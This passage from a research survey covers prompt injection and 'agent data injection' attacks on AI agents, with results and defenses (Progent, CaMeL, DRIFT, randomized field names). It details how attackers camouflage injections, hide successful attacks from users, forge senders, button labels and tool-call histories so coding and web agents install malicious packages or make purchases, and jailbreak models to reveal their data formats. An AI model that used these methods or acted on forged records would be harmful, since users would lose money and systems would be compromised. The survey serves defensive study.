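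An attacker can also imitate the surrounding document's vocabulary and tone. *Blind Spots in the Guard* (Pai, 2026) calls this domain camouflage and tests it on 45 tasks involving financial, legal and general documents. The attacker wanted the agent to reach a wrong conclusion, such as recommending the sale of a stock. The blunt version ordered the agent to reach that conclusion, while the camouflaged version presented it as expert analysis. The detector was a language model given three blunt attacks and two harmless documents as examples. Llama 3.1 8B caught 93.8% of the blunt injections but only 9.7% of the camouflaged ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash caught all of the blunt injections and 55.6% of the camouflaged ones.

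When Llama missed an attack, it nearly always labeled it harmless with high confidence, so an operator couldn't find these attacks by reviewing uncertain cases. The camouflaged injections were harder to detect than the blunt ones, but they succeeded less often against a single Llama agent (11.8% compared with 18.9%). The model that wrote the camouflaged injections could read the whole document, which is more than Pai's own threat model allows the attacker.

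### Camouflage against prompt-level defenses

Pai (2026), in *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks*, then used the same 45 tasks to test three defenses that don't need to detect the injection: spotlighting with delimiters, prompt sandwiching, and paraphrasing, in which Claude Haiku rewrote the document in neutral language before the agent read it. The study had 3,510 trials, and each figure in the table comes from 90 of them.

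| Defense | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 22.2% | 21.1% |
| Spotlighting | 6.7% | 23.3% | 20.0% |
| Sandwiching | 8.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% |
| Paraphrasing | 4.4% | 10.0% | 3.3% |

How well a defense works can depend heavily on the form of the attack. On Gemini, spotlighting cut the attack success rate of a blunt command from 38.9% to 11.1% but hardly affected the camouflaged version. It also appeared to work on Claude Haiku, but successful attacks fell only from 13 to 6, which could be chance.

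Paraphrasing worked on all three models without reducing the share of tasks the agents completed, though Llama still reached the attacker's conclusion in 13.3% of the financial tasks. Pai says paraphrasing works because it removes authoritative phrasing but keeps the facts. If so, it should be less effective against an attacker who states the false conclusion as a fact, an attack close to agent data injection. None of these attackers adapted to the paraphrasing, and all the documents were synthetic.

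Which version of an attack is more persuasive also varies between tests. In this study, undefended Gemini followed the blunt command more often than the camouflaged text (38.9% compared with 21.1%). In *Blind Spots in the Guard*, which used the same tasks and a wider range of blunt commands, it followed the camouflaged text more often (65.9% compared with 55.4%). These results are stronger evidence that camouflage helps attacks get past detectors than that it helps them steer agents.

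### Hiding the attack from the user

Ordinary wording can hide an attack from a filter, but the user may still notice it if the agent reports what it did. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, therefore divide the attack success rate into two parts:

ASR = CSR + OSR

The covert success rate (CSR) counts successful attacks that the agent's final reply does not reveal, and the overt success rate (OSR) counts the rest. GPT-4o judged whether each reply revealed the attack.

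Across 2,087 successful attacks, whether an attack was covert or overt depended largely on what the agent did last. An agent that stops after the attacker's action tends to report that action, while one that goes back to the user's task tends to report only the task. The agent went back to the task in 67.7% of the covert cases and ended with the attacker's action in 70.9% of the overt cases.

They then designed an attack, ICoA, that is worded to look like a follow-up from the user and then directs the agent back to the original task. They tested it on 949 pairs of user and injection tasks from AgentDojo, with four models and five defenses. The table gives the results without a defense.

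| Target model | ASR | CSR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 36.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.5% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.5% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.8% | 38.5% |

Defenses reduced the number of successful attacks, but those that remained were often covert. On Qwen3-235B, a defense called Task Shield, which checks each tool call against the user's task, lowered the attack success rate to 11.2%, with covert attacks accounting for 10.8 of those percentage points. An operator who relies on users to report what gets past a defense would miss most of these cases. "Covert" describes only the agent's final reply, so a user could still notice a strange payment on a bank statement, and the agent may not have completed the user's task correctly.

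Other attacks exploit what happens earlier in a run. In *The Long Con on the Web*, by Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), a malicious website gives a coding agent five pieces of correct help before making a harmful request. With up to two attempts per environment, the attack succeeded in 71.4% of 56 simulated business environments, on average across the three agents tested.

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, studied an attacker who controls a service that a coding agent uses and can change the service's error messages as the agent responds. Against GPT-5.4-mini, the same planted text succeeded 8.9% of the time in a static file and 93.3% of the time as feedback on the agent's action.

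### Training the attacker and defender together

Yang and colleagues built their defense, CoDeL, on the idea that defenses miss these attacks because their training data lacked them, and that better data will close the gap. In each round, a language model uses a tree search related to AgentVigil's to look for injections that beat the current defender. The search favors attacks that succeed often and take effect late. The defender then trains on the attacks that worked, along with harmless tasks.

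The training rewards the defender separately for safety and for progress. Refusing an injection earns 2.00 points and obeying it costs 8.00. A step that advances the user's task earns 1.20, and a wasted step costs 2.50. On harmless content, the defender gets the 2.00 safety points automatically, so a useful step earns 3.20. Obeying an attack costs 10.50 in total, and declining and stopping costs 0.50 either way. If p is the probability that the content is an attack, acting and declining are equally good when

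3.20(1 − p) − 10.50p = −0.50

which gives p ≈ 27%. The defender should decline when it considers an attack more likely than that. A larger penalty for obeying would lower the threshold and make blanket refusal more attractive.

The results below are for AgentDojo, with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B as the agents' models.

| Defense | Qwen, ASR | Qwen, clean utility | Llama, ASR | Llama, clean utility |
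|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 63.2% | 18.9% | 72.7% |
| PIGuard | 17.0% | 64.0% | 22.9% | 18.4% |
| TSGuard | 8.3% | 58.3% | 3.4% | 18.4% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 6.8% | 45.6% | 2.5% | 45.6% |
| CoDeL | 4.2% | 77.9% | 5.1% | 81.9% |

CoDeL's advantage is clearest in clean utility. Meta-SecAlign and TSGuard stopped more attacks on Llama, but agents using them completed far fewer tasks. CoDeL even had higher clean utility than the undefended models, probably because its training also rewarded progress on AgentDojo tasks.

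Changing the attacks during training accounts for only part of the gain. Training the Qwen defender on a fixed set of attacks lowered ASR from 36.4% with no defense to 9.7%. The search lowered it further to 4.2% and raised clean utility from 70.4% to 77.9%. When the developers froze the defender and let only the attacker improve, the attacker's success rate rose from 27.3% to 66.2%.

The best evidence that the training generalizes comes from attacks CoDeL had not trained on. AutoDojo's attacks succeeded 8.1% of the time against CoDeL and 18.9% against Meta-SecAlign. On ASPI, another set of attacks that adapt to the defense, the rates were 12.4% and 17.5%. Both sets build on AgentDojo, where CoDeL had trained, so they test new wording more than new settings. CoDeL also did best on 132 delayed attacks, but its own attacker had produced them.

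The study supports a limited version of the reply, which is that varied, adaptive training data can make a small model much more robust without making it refuse ordinary work. Yang and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they don't report a search as large as the one Nasr and colleagues used to defeat Meta-SecAlign.

### False alarms on harmless instructions

Adding disguised attacks to a filter's training data can also make the filter flag more harmless text, because manuals, invoices and to-do lists contain instructions too. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that a combination of defenses wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless retrieved texts, mostly ones with instruction-like language, such as technical documentation. If an agent reads 20 emails and each has an independent 5.7% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one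 is

1 − 0.943²⁰ ≈ 69%

Training on harmless examples helps, but it can replace one shortcut with a narrower one. In *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), a model trained with StruQ refused about 70% of 61 harmless samples containing words such as "ignore", including an explanation of how to ignore whitespace when comparing files. Another defense, trained on harmless security documents marked as safe, accepted advice on overriding a timeout setting but refused advice on bypassing a certificate check during development. It had learned to react to such words only alongside security terms.

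Filters differ in how often trigger words cause false alarms. *InjecGuard*'s NotInject set consists of harmless sentences with up to three trigger words each. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the Granite filter's false alarms rose from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three, while two other filters had none. A filter that rarely flags anything will also have few false alarms, so these figures mean little without its detection rate. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) notes that NotInject may understate the problem on realistic text.

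Szczepaniak and colleagues trained existing filters on conditional injections, a type of attack missing from the filters' earlier training data, and reduced successful attacks from 34.3% to about 8%. Their own filter, DeFuse, reduced them to 3.0% at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. But DeFuse was trained on real office emails as harmless examples and computer-generated injections as attacks, so it could partly be recognizing the generator's style. The researchers acknowledge that it detects surface form and isn't built to withstand an attacker who adapts to it.

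A filter that reads only the planted text will still make some errors no matter how many examples it is given, especially when users rely on outside content for details, as in AutoDojo's bill-paying tasks. The filter needs the user's request to judge whether a payment is part of the task, and it needs reliable information about the source to judge whether the invoice is genuine.

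## Agent data injection: false data taken for trusted data

In agent data injection, the attacker plants text that the model mistakes for trusted data, such as a sender's name, a button's label or the record of an earlier tool call. The agent then does what its user asked, using the false value. For example, an agent that checks who sent an invoice to judge whether it is genuine can be fooled if the attacker can forge the sender's name. Choi, Kim and colleagues introduced the attack in July 2026 in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, and tested it on six models, on several widely used web and coding agents, and against seven kinds of defense.

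### Trusted and untrusted data

Agent data is everything an agent takes in while it works, such as emails, web pages and tool results, other than instructions from its user and developer. Choi and colleagues divide it into trusted data, D_T, and untrusted data, D_U. Trusted data comes from the tool or the agent itself. When an email tool returns a message, the tool's code writes the field names, such as "sender" and "body", and the mail service supplies the sender's address. Untrusted data is anything an outsider can write, in this case the text of the subject line and body. Trusted data can still be false, because "trusted" refers only to where a value comes from, but an agent has little other evidence when it decides whose message to believe.

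Both kinds of data reach the model together, in one tool result. Let I stand for the instructions and D_A for the attacker's text, and let D_U ∥ D_A be the untrusted data with that text inside it. In instruction injection, the model responds almost as if the attacker's text belonged to the instructions:

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ∥ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I ∥ D_A, (D_T, D_U))

In agent data injection, the model responds almost as if the attacker's text belonged to the trusted data:

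LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ∥ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ∥ D_A, D_U))

The left-hand sides are identical because in both attacks the attacker can write only in places open to outsiders. The attacks differ on the right-hand side, in where the text seems to have come from. Even a defense that always keeps D_A out of I may do nothing to keep it out of D_T.

Suppose an email tool returns a single message from a stranger. Partway through the body, the stranger has added text formatted like the end of that message and the start of another from a colleague called Alice. The model mistakes the one email for two. If the user asks the agent to do what Alice wants, the agent carries out the request that the stranger wrote in her name. The planted text doesn't need to tell the agent to ignore anyone or to change its task.

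Choi and colleagues confirmed that ChatGPT and Claude, when connected to email, can name a forged sender if the user asks who wrote a message. They also tried the attack on Claude Code connected to a Slack workspace. An ordinary member posted a message containing a second, forged message, and the agent's summary attributed the forged message to the channel's administrator.

### Why a model accepts inexact punctuation

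Software marks the structure of data with delimiters, characters that show where one piece ends and the next begins. JSON, a common format for tool results, puts names and values in quotation marks and groups them into records with braces. A parser, the part of an ordinary program that reads such data, follows exact rules. If an email's body contains a quotation mark, the tool escapes it by putting a backslash in front, and the parser then treats the mark as part of the text. Escaping is a standard protection against older attacks such as SQL injection, in which an attacker types a delimiter into a web form so that a database reads part of the entry as a command. Those attacks work only if the attacker puts exactly the right character in the right place.

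A language model has no such rules. It infers structure from patterns in the text, and a quotation mark preceded by a backslash still looks much like a quotation mark. Choi and colleagues call such characters probabilistic delimiters. The tool handles them as plain text, but the model often reads them as real boundaries. Earlier prompt injections also imitated delimiters, but Choi and colleagues say those attacks copied them exactly. A person can still read every word of the forged record, though it is unclear whether the altered punctuation counts as encoding.

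To measure how often models make this mistake, Choi and colleagues tested them outside an agent. They gave the models tool results and asked simple questions, such as who wrote the first comment or how many events a calendar holds. Of the 157 test cases, 112 were in JSON and 45 were lists of web-page elements. Most of the JSON came from real GitHub and Google Workspace records with personal details removed, and the web pages were synthetic. An attack counted as a success if the model's answer contained the attacker's false value.

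| Model | ASR, JSON | ASR, web page | Correct answers without attack, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100.0% | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% | 81.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% | 83.9% |

The percentages of correct answers fit the full 157 cases, but the attack success rates fit smaller sets of about 67 attacks on JSON and only 15 on web pages, which makes the web-page results imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5's 33.3% on web pages would then be 5 successful attacks out of 15. GPT-5.2's 15 out of 15 is still too far above that to be chance. On JSON, the success rates for all six models fall within 12 percentage points of one another, so a larger or newer model offered little protection.

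The two formats also differ in how exact the forgery has to be. In JSON, the choice of punctuation made little difference against GPT-5.2. The ASR was 41.8% with escaped quotation marks, 43.3% with curly ones and 38.8% with dollar signs in their place. On web pages, the real delimiters worked every time, while four inexact versions worked in 20.0% to 53.3% of cases. The evidence that models accept inexact delimiters is therefore strong for JSON and weaker for web pages. Inexact delimiters matter less on web pages, though, because an attacker can usually write the real ones, which web agents don't escape.

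The layout of the forged record mattered more than its punctuation. On JSON, the attack success rate across the six models was 31.3–43.3% when the planted text formed a complete record with all the expected fields, and 11.8–20.0% when it consisted of loose fields that didn't form a valid record. The models seem to respond to the shape of the whole record, even when its punctuation is wrong.

### A wrong click, a forged author and a forged history

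Choi and colleagues demonstrated the attack on working products in three ways. Each forges a different kind of trusted data.

A web agent usually reads a page as a list made by a tool, not as raw code. Each button, link and piece of text in the list has a label, typically a number that rises by one from item to item. When the model chooses a label to click, the agent looks it up in a private table and clicks the matching element on the page. The attacker posts a product review containing text laid out like another list entry, a "Read More" button with the label that belongs to "Buy Now". Because the numbers follow the order of the page, the attacker can work out the right one beforehand. When the user asks for a summary of the reviews, the agent tries to open the rest of a review and buys the product instead. The attack doesn't change the page's real buttons or the agent's table.

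The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source agent Nanobrowser. Antigravity also identifies elements by their screen coordinates, which the attacker could forge too.

In the next demonstration, a developer has run into an error that people are discussing on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anyone can comment there, so the developer tells a coding agent to apply only the fix recommended by the project's maintainer. The attacker posts a comment that contains what looks like a second comment, which shows the maintainer's role beside its author's name and recommends installing a malicious package. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all took the forged comment as the maintainer's and ran the command. The same agents generally refused such commands when an unknown user posted them under that user's own name.

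In the forged-history attack, a developer asks the agent to review a proposed change to a project and merge it if it looks good. The agent first reads the description, which the attacker wrote, and would normally fetch the code next. The description contains a fake record of that fetch, with harmless-looking code as the result. The model treats the code as already fetched, approves the harmless version, and merges the real change, which is malicious. All three coding agents did this. Forging a tool call gives the attacker more freedom than forging a name or a label, because a fake result can contain anything a tool might return.

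All of these agents except Nanobrowser come from large developers, and several ask for the user's approval before acting. Choi and colleagues found that these requests gave users little help. Claude in Chrome asked to click something on the site without naming the element or giving a reason. The coding agents displayed the command with an explanation, but the model that wrote the explanation had already treated the forged data as real. For the malicious package, Claude Code described the installation as the maintainer's suggestion. Choi and colleagues conclude from the content of the dialogs, without a user test, that users would probably approve. A cautious developer could still open the GitHub page and see who wrote the comment, but having to check everything by hand would remove most of the benefit of using the agent.

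The click attack failed on ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser. Atlas generates a random label for each page element when it runs, so an attacker writing a review in advance can't know which label "Buy Now" will have. In the test without an agent, every web-page attack succeeded against OpenAI's two models, which suggests that the random labels protected Atlas, not a more resistant model.

### Vendor responses and later tests

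Choi and colleagues reported the problems to the vendors before publishing. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser had not replied when the paper appeared. According to The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026), Woohyuk Choi said all three companies had confirmed the attack but the team had "not been informed of any fix, whether shipped or planned." A vendor could have fixed the problem without telling the researchers. The article mentions no known use of the attack outside research.

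In *Agent Data Injection*, a post on the laboratory's website, Choi reports that the click attack still works on later models, including Claude Opus 4.8. The security company FPT IS, in an account also titled *Agent Data Injection* that draws partly on Choi's material, dates this test to July 2026 and adds that the attack also succeeded with Claude Sonnet 5. The group that devised the attack ran these repeat tests, so they show that the problem persists in newer models but are not an independent replication.

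According to FPT IS, after the purchase had gone through, Opus 4.8 recognized the disguised button, identified the review as an injection and refused to click "OK" on the confirmation, which would only have closed the receipt. The model could evidently recognize the attack once it saw the result, but the purchase took one click, so there was no later step at which the model could have stopped it.

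FPT IS also describes the approval process differently from the paper. It says Claude in Chrome shows the user a plan at the start and then acts without asking again before each click. The product may have changed between the two tests, or the tests may have used different settings. Neither arrangement would have warned the user, because a plan made before the agent reads the page can't mention a click that the page will cause.

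### Data attacks and instruction attacks on AgentDojo

The demonstrations show only that the attack is possible. To measure how often it works, Choi and colleagues added 108 data attacks to AgentDojo and ran them on an agent using GPT-5.2. They used 96 user tasks and, for comparison, 935 of the benchmark's existing instruction attacks. They also changed the tool results from AgentDojo's usual YAML to JSON, which real tools use more often.

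| Defense | Data attacks that succeeded, of 108 | ASR, data attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 54 | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 49 | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | 44 | 40.7% |
| Randomized field names | 31 | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, no policies | 27 | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | 25 | 23.1% |
| Progent | 24 | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | 0 | 0.0% |

The instruction attacks succeeded in at most 0.7% of cases in all of these settings. With no added defense, they succeeded in only 0.2% of cases, or about 2 in 935. GPT-5.2's own training therefore accounts for nearly all of the resistance, and we can learn little from comparing the two attacks about what the added defenses do against instructions. Press accounts have nonetheless presented the results as the same defenses stopping one attack and failing against the other.

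Instruction injection can still work on such models. The search by Nasr and colleagues usually succeeded against an undefended GPT-5 Mini agent that had resisted every static attack. The 935 attacks come from a benchmark that has been public since 2024, so Choi and colleagues were comparing a familiar attack with a new one. A search for better instructions might have narrowed the gap. The data attacks were not adapted to the defenses either, so an attacker might achieve more than 49.1%.

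The scoring program checked the agent's tool calls, the state of the simulated environment and the final answer, so an attack could count as successful if it caused a wrong total in a reply or a misdirected payment. Of the 108 attacks, 55 were in the workspace environment and only 9 in banking. The overall success rate is therefore a poor measure of the risk of losing money.

### Why the defenses failed

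Llama Prompt Guard 2, a filter from Meta, flagged 326 of the 935 instruction attacks and none of the 108 data attacks. A forged email record consists of names, addresses and ordinary content, so it contains none of the phrases that such a filter is trained to detect. Choi and colleagues suggest training filters on forged records. The earlier results on disguised injections give some reason to expect that this would improve detection but also cause false alarms, since developers often paste real records and tool output into emails and comments.

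AlignmentCheck screens the agent's actions instead, using a second model that reads the whole run and checks whether each action fits the user's request. In a data attack the actions do fit, since the user asked for the maintainer's fix and the agent is applying what it takes to be that fix. AlignmentCheck allowed 94 of the 108 attacks and referred the other 14 to a person, but it identified the injected data as the cause in only one. It gave unrelated reasons for the other 13, which could lead a reviewer to look in the wrong place and approve the action.

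IsolateGPT has the agent plan its steps before it reads any outside content. This stops an attacker from adding a step, but the tool results still supply values for the planned steps, such as which file to open or whom to reply to. Successful attacks fell from 53 to 44. Choi and colleagues suspect that the component that runs the tools is more sensitive to the expected layout of the results, but they did not test this.

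Progent, which blocks tool calls that no rule allows, did better because some of its rules also limit the details of a call. If a rule allows payments, a forged account number gets through unless the rule also fixes the recipient. Progent stopped nearly all the attacks in its developers' own tests, but most of those attacks required calls that the user's task didn't need, whereas data injection can succeed with calls that the task does need.

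Choi and colleagues tested three versions of CaMeL, which separates the model that chooses tool calls from the model that reads untrusted text. In the version with no policies, this separation was the only protection, and 27 attacks succeeded. The attacker can't instruct the model that chooses tool calls, but the model that reads untrusted text still has to answer questions such as who sent an email, and a forged record leads it to return the wrong answer.

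The normal version of CaMeL also labels each value with its source and applies policies on how the agent may use it. It should have stopped many of the remaining attacks, but it allowed 25. Choi and colleagues traced this to a bug in the published code, which they reported to CaMeL's developers. When the reading model extracted a value from a tool result, the code failed to copy the "untrusted" label onto the new value, so the policies treated it as safe. The 23.1% is therefore a fair measure of the code as tested, but weak evidence about the design, because the policies lacked the labels they depend on.

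The strict version also tracks indirect influence, where untrusted data affects a decision without appearing in the result. It stopped all 108 attacks, but the agent's clean utility fell from 86.5% to 36.5% (from 83 to 35 of 96 tasks). Part of the perfect score may come from this loss, because an agent that can't finish a task often can't carry out an attack that depends on it. Choi and colleagues also had to extend the policies to cover the agent's final answer, and they note that writing complete policies would be much harder outside a benchmark.

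### Random names and stripped punctuation

Two simpler defenses act on the data's format. Randomization adds an unpredictable string, called a nonce, to the parts of the data that an attacker would need to copy. On web pages, the nonce replaces the numbered labels, as in Atlas. In JSON, it is a six-character suffix on every field name, and an added instruction tells the model to trust only fields with the correct suffix. If each character can be a lowercase letter or a digit, there are 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, possible suffixes, so guessing is impractical unless the suffix leaks.

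In the test without an agent, randomization cut the ASR from 31.3–43.3% to at most 3.0% on JSON, and to zero for every model on web pages. The share of correct answers on JSON stayed within one percentage point of its earlier level for GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and the two Gemini models, but fell from 81.2% to 74.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 83.9% to 78.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Choi and colleagues also tested what happens when the attacker knows the random string. On web pages, the attack worked again, with an ASR of 60.0–100.0%. The ASR for Claude Opus 4.5 was 73.3%, compared with 33.3% under ordinary numbering, so a leaked random label may be worse than a plain number, though this again seems to involve only 15 attacks. On JSON, the ASR stayed at 3.0% or below even when the attacker used the correct suffix. Choi and colleagues take this as confirmation that the defense works, but secrecy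 can't be the reason, because the attacker had the secret. The added instruction may have made the models more suspicious of anything in the body of a message. Testing the instruction without the suffixes would show whether this is right.

On AgentDojo, randomization was less effective, cutting the ASR only from 49.1% to 28.7%. The attacks that still worked mostly added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole. If the user asks for the total of recent transactions, a forged transaction changes the total even though its field names carry no valid suffix, because the model only has to include it in the sum. Attacks that depended on the model reading one specific field failed.

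Clean utility with randomized names was 83.3%, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent and 81.4% for Progent. Progent stopped seven more attacks but needs a language model to write its rules. Randomization needs only a small change to the tool's output, which makes it the simplest of the defenses that had a clear effect. However, it works only on data with named fields or labeled elements, because free-form text such as Markdown documents has nothing to attach a suffix to.

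Sanitization strips every untrusted field of characters that could serve as delimiters. A database parser recognizes only a few specific delimiters, so escaping or removing those is enough. A model may accept many substitutes for the usual delimiters, so the sanitizer has to remove quotation marks, brackets and other punctuation. This reduced the attack success rate to at most 3.0% on JSON, but on web pages the rate was still 26.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 18.3% for Gemini 3 Flash.

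Sanitization also damaged legitimate content, since web addresses and file paths are full of the characters it removes. With sanitization, the models answered 67.9–72.3% of the JSON questions correctly, down from 81.2–84.8%. On web pages, they answered 67.2–80.6% correctly, down from near-perfect scores. Choi and colleagues consider this defense impractical. Removing punctuation only from fields where it is unnecessary, such as people's names, would do less harm, but it would leave message bodies exposed, where attackers have the most room.

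Both defenses are meant to help the model read the structure correctly. *SPILLWAY* (2026) instead uses ordinary code, which can already parse the structure, to collect the identity fields of tool results, such as addresses and account names, into an index before any model interprets them. The agent can send something to a target that appears in a tool result only if the target is in the index and does not also appear in free text, unless a rule for delegated tasks covers it. A sender forged inside an email's body would never enter the index, because the code treats it as part of the body.

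Requiring that a target not also appear in free text helps here, because an attacker can copy a genuine value into a forged record, as in the click attack. But this also rules out some legitimate targets, since people often repeat their own address in a message. *SPILLWAY* also assumes that the identity fields are trustworthy, so its threat model excludes services that let attackers choose what goes into them.

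### Forged data and merely false content

Choi and colleagues distinguish data injection from other false content, such as false figures on a web page, because in data injection the model attributes the text to someone or something other than its real source. As an example of deception without this misattribution, they cite another group's work on attackers who hide invented work experience in a résumé to deceive an automated screening system. The system correctly treats the false experience as part of the résumé.

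Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found evidence that this distinction matters while building *CLAWSAFETY*, a benchmark of 120 attacks on personal agents with access to a user's files and email. They tried 12 web page designs to make agents adopt false values. The designs ranged from plain pages to professional-looking dashboards in which the false value differed from the true one by only a few digits, and the researchers also added cover stories such as an account migration. None of the designs compromised any of the frontier models. The agents compared the page with the user's own files, found a different value there and kept the value from the files.

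A forged record avoids this comparison partly by changing its apparent source, and agents trust some sources more than others. Across the *CLAWSAFETY* tests, attacks succeeded 38.4% of the time on average through web pages, 60.5% through emails from apparently trusted senders, and 69.4% through files of standing instructions. In a smaller test on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Wei et al. replaced coworkers' names with job titles, so that the agent could no longer match an email's sender to a person it knew. It then leaked 19 of 40 secrets, down from all 40. An attacker who forges a sender's name is therefore exploiting something the agent relies on heavily.

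A forged record also tends to concern facts that the agent can't check elsewhere. A treasury agent can check an account number against a local file, but an agent that reads who wrote a comment usually has only the tool result. The lack of a second source may explain more of the difference than the forgery itself, because the two studies never tested the same false value with and without a forged source. The 12 failures were also drafts written while designing a benchmark, so they don't establish a success rate.

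False content can deceive an agent without any forgery. Wei and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 three fake alerts with the same styling and delivery. Two told the agent to update a record, and it refused both, although it repeated the false value in one of its warnings. The third stated that an infrastructure identifier did not match the live system. The agent accepted this and included it in a report for a vice president as an obstacle that had to be resolved. Wei and colleagues conclude that the model's defenses respond to commands but not to statements. Three cases are weak evidence for a general rule, but the result is consistent with how poorly filters detect attacks that contain no commands.

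They also got an agent to accept a fraudulent bank routing number by planting it in five places, including two sets of meeting notes and a list of payees. Planting it in a single file had failed because the agent noticed that it conflicted with all the other files. The five-place attack required more access than their threat model allows, since that model limits the attacker to one channel. The results suggest that the agents protect themselves mainly by checking whether sources agree, which can't help when there is only one source or when the attacker has written most of them. In AutoDojo's successful attack on a bill-paying agent, the bill was the only source, because the user had told the agent to take the payee from it.

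### What the attacker has to know

Choi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the format in which the agent presents data to its model. This assumption is important because forged records worked much better when they were complete, and a complete record needs the right fields in the right arrangement. The punctuation doesn't have to be exact, which makes the attacker's job easier, but the attacker still has to know the fields and their arrangement to forge a complete record.

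The researchers recovered 13 formats, 8 of them without attacking a model. Some agents display their tool results, one is open source, and others run on the user's own computer, where a researcher can reverse-engineer the program or intercept its traffic. The other 5 formats exist only on the vendors' servers. They include the formats for tool-call records, which the forged-history attack needs, and for emails in ChatGPT and Claude. The researchers obtained these 5 with a jailbreak that persuaded the model over several turns to reveal its own format.

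A jailbreak may fail to reveal the format, and Choi and colleagues leave a systematic study of this step to later work. Choi told The Hacker News that jailbreaking worked on GPT, Claude and Gemini models with varying amounts of effort, and that a company's smaller models, which are easier to jailbreak, tend to use the same format as its larger ones. Choi expects formats to remain recoverable because models can't be reliably prevented from revealing them. An attacker who recovers a product's format could use it against every user until the vendor changes it.

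The attacker also has to anticipate roughly what the user will ask for. The forged maintainer is useful only if someone asks for the maintainer's fix, and the forged code review only if someone asks for a review. Both requests are routine on GitHub, and the text can stay in place until someone makes one. The click attack also needs the right number for the "Buy Now" button, which could change if the page changes.

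Keeping the format secret is therefore a weak defense, but making part of it unpredictable can work well. Choi and colleagues also reverse-engineered the format of ChatGPT Atlas, but the click attack failed because it needed a label that didn't exist until the agent opened the page.

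## Defenses that limit what the agent can do

System-level defenses restrict what an agent does after reading a text, so they don't have to recognize an attack from its wording. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the electricity bill in a file. The agent can read files, send money and send email. The amount and the company's account number appear only in the file, which an attacker can edit. The attacker might add a request to email the user's bank statements to an outside address, which adds a step to the task. Or the attacker might replace the account number, which redirects a payment the user asked for.

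| Defense | Added step: email the statements | Changed account number |
|---|---|---|
| Tool filter | Fails, because the agent has no email tool | Succeeds |
| Progent | Fails unless someone approves a new rule | Succeeds unless a rule fixes the right payee |
| DRIFT | Fails if a language model judges it off-task | Usually succeeds |
| CaMeL | Fails, because the program has no such step | Fails if a policy covers the payment |
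| ROPE | Fails, because no trusted source contains the address | Fails, but so does the genuine payment |

These outcomes follow from how the defenses work and are not test results.

### Tool filters and Progent

With a tool filter, a language model reads the user's request before the agent starts, picks the tools the task needs, and removes the rest. If the task is to pay the electricity bill, it would keep file reading and payment and remove email. An injection then can't make the agent email the statements, however it is worded. But the filter doesn't check the arguments of tool calls, so it would also allow a payment to the attacker.

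The model that picks the tools reads only the user's request, so the attacker can't mislead it, but it can still choose badly. If the user asks the agent to do whatever a file says, the request doesn't show which tools the job needs, and the agent can't get back a tool the filter has removed. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a tool filter on Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped every AgentDojo attack tested but left the agent able to complete only 10.4% of its tasks.

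Progent also checks arguments. Each of its rules allows or forbids calls to one tool under certain conditions, such as when the call has a particular recipient. Ordinary code compares every call with the rules, so rewording an injection can't change whether a given call is allowed.

A language model writes the rules, however, and may need to revise them as the agent learns more. It first decides whether the latest tool call might require an update, without seeing the result. If so, it reads the result, which may contain the attacker's text, and proposes a new policy P′. An SMT solver, a program that tests whether logical formulas can be true, then checks whether

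A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

where A(P) is the set of calls that the current policy P allows. If this holds, the update adds no permissions, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise the update needs approval.

This check doesn't determine who should receive the payment. The request names no account, so the first policy may allow payments to any account. After the agent reads the file, the model can narrow the rule to the account number in it. That update only removes permissions, so it takes effect without approval even if the number is the attacker's. A stricter first policy would allow no payments, and permitting one later would require approval, but the approver would have to know the company's real account number.

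Progent's attack success rate (ASR) on AgentDojo was 1.0% when Shi and colleagues approved every policy update automatically. The rate was 2.5% with the first policy alone and zero with human review of the updates. Only 6% of updates added permissions, so reviewers had little to approve. But the zero rate depends on reviewers rejecting every malicious address, which is hard when the address is an unfamiliar account number.

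*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that handwritten policies are error-prone and that an injection in a tool result may lead to an update that relaxes the rules. The solver addresses the second problem only if someone rejects bad updates.

### DRIFT and CaMeL

*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to plan the task before the agent reads any outside content. The model lists the expected tool calls and writes a checklist of what each argument should be or where it should come from. For the bill, the plan is to read the file and then pay the account named in it. DRIFT allows a later call that departs from the plan if it only reads data. If the call changes data or contacts a third party, a language model judges whether it fits the user's intention. If it doesn't fit, DRIFT refers the call to the user, which the developers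 counted as a refusal in their tests.

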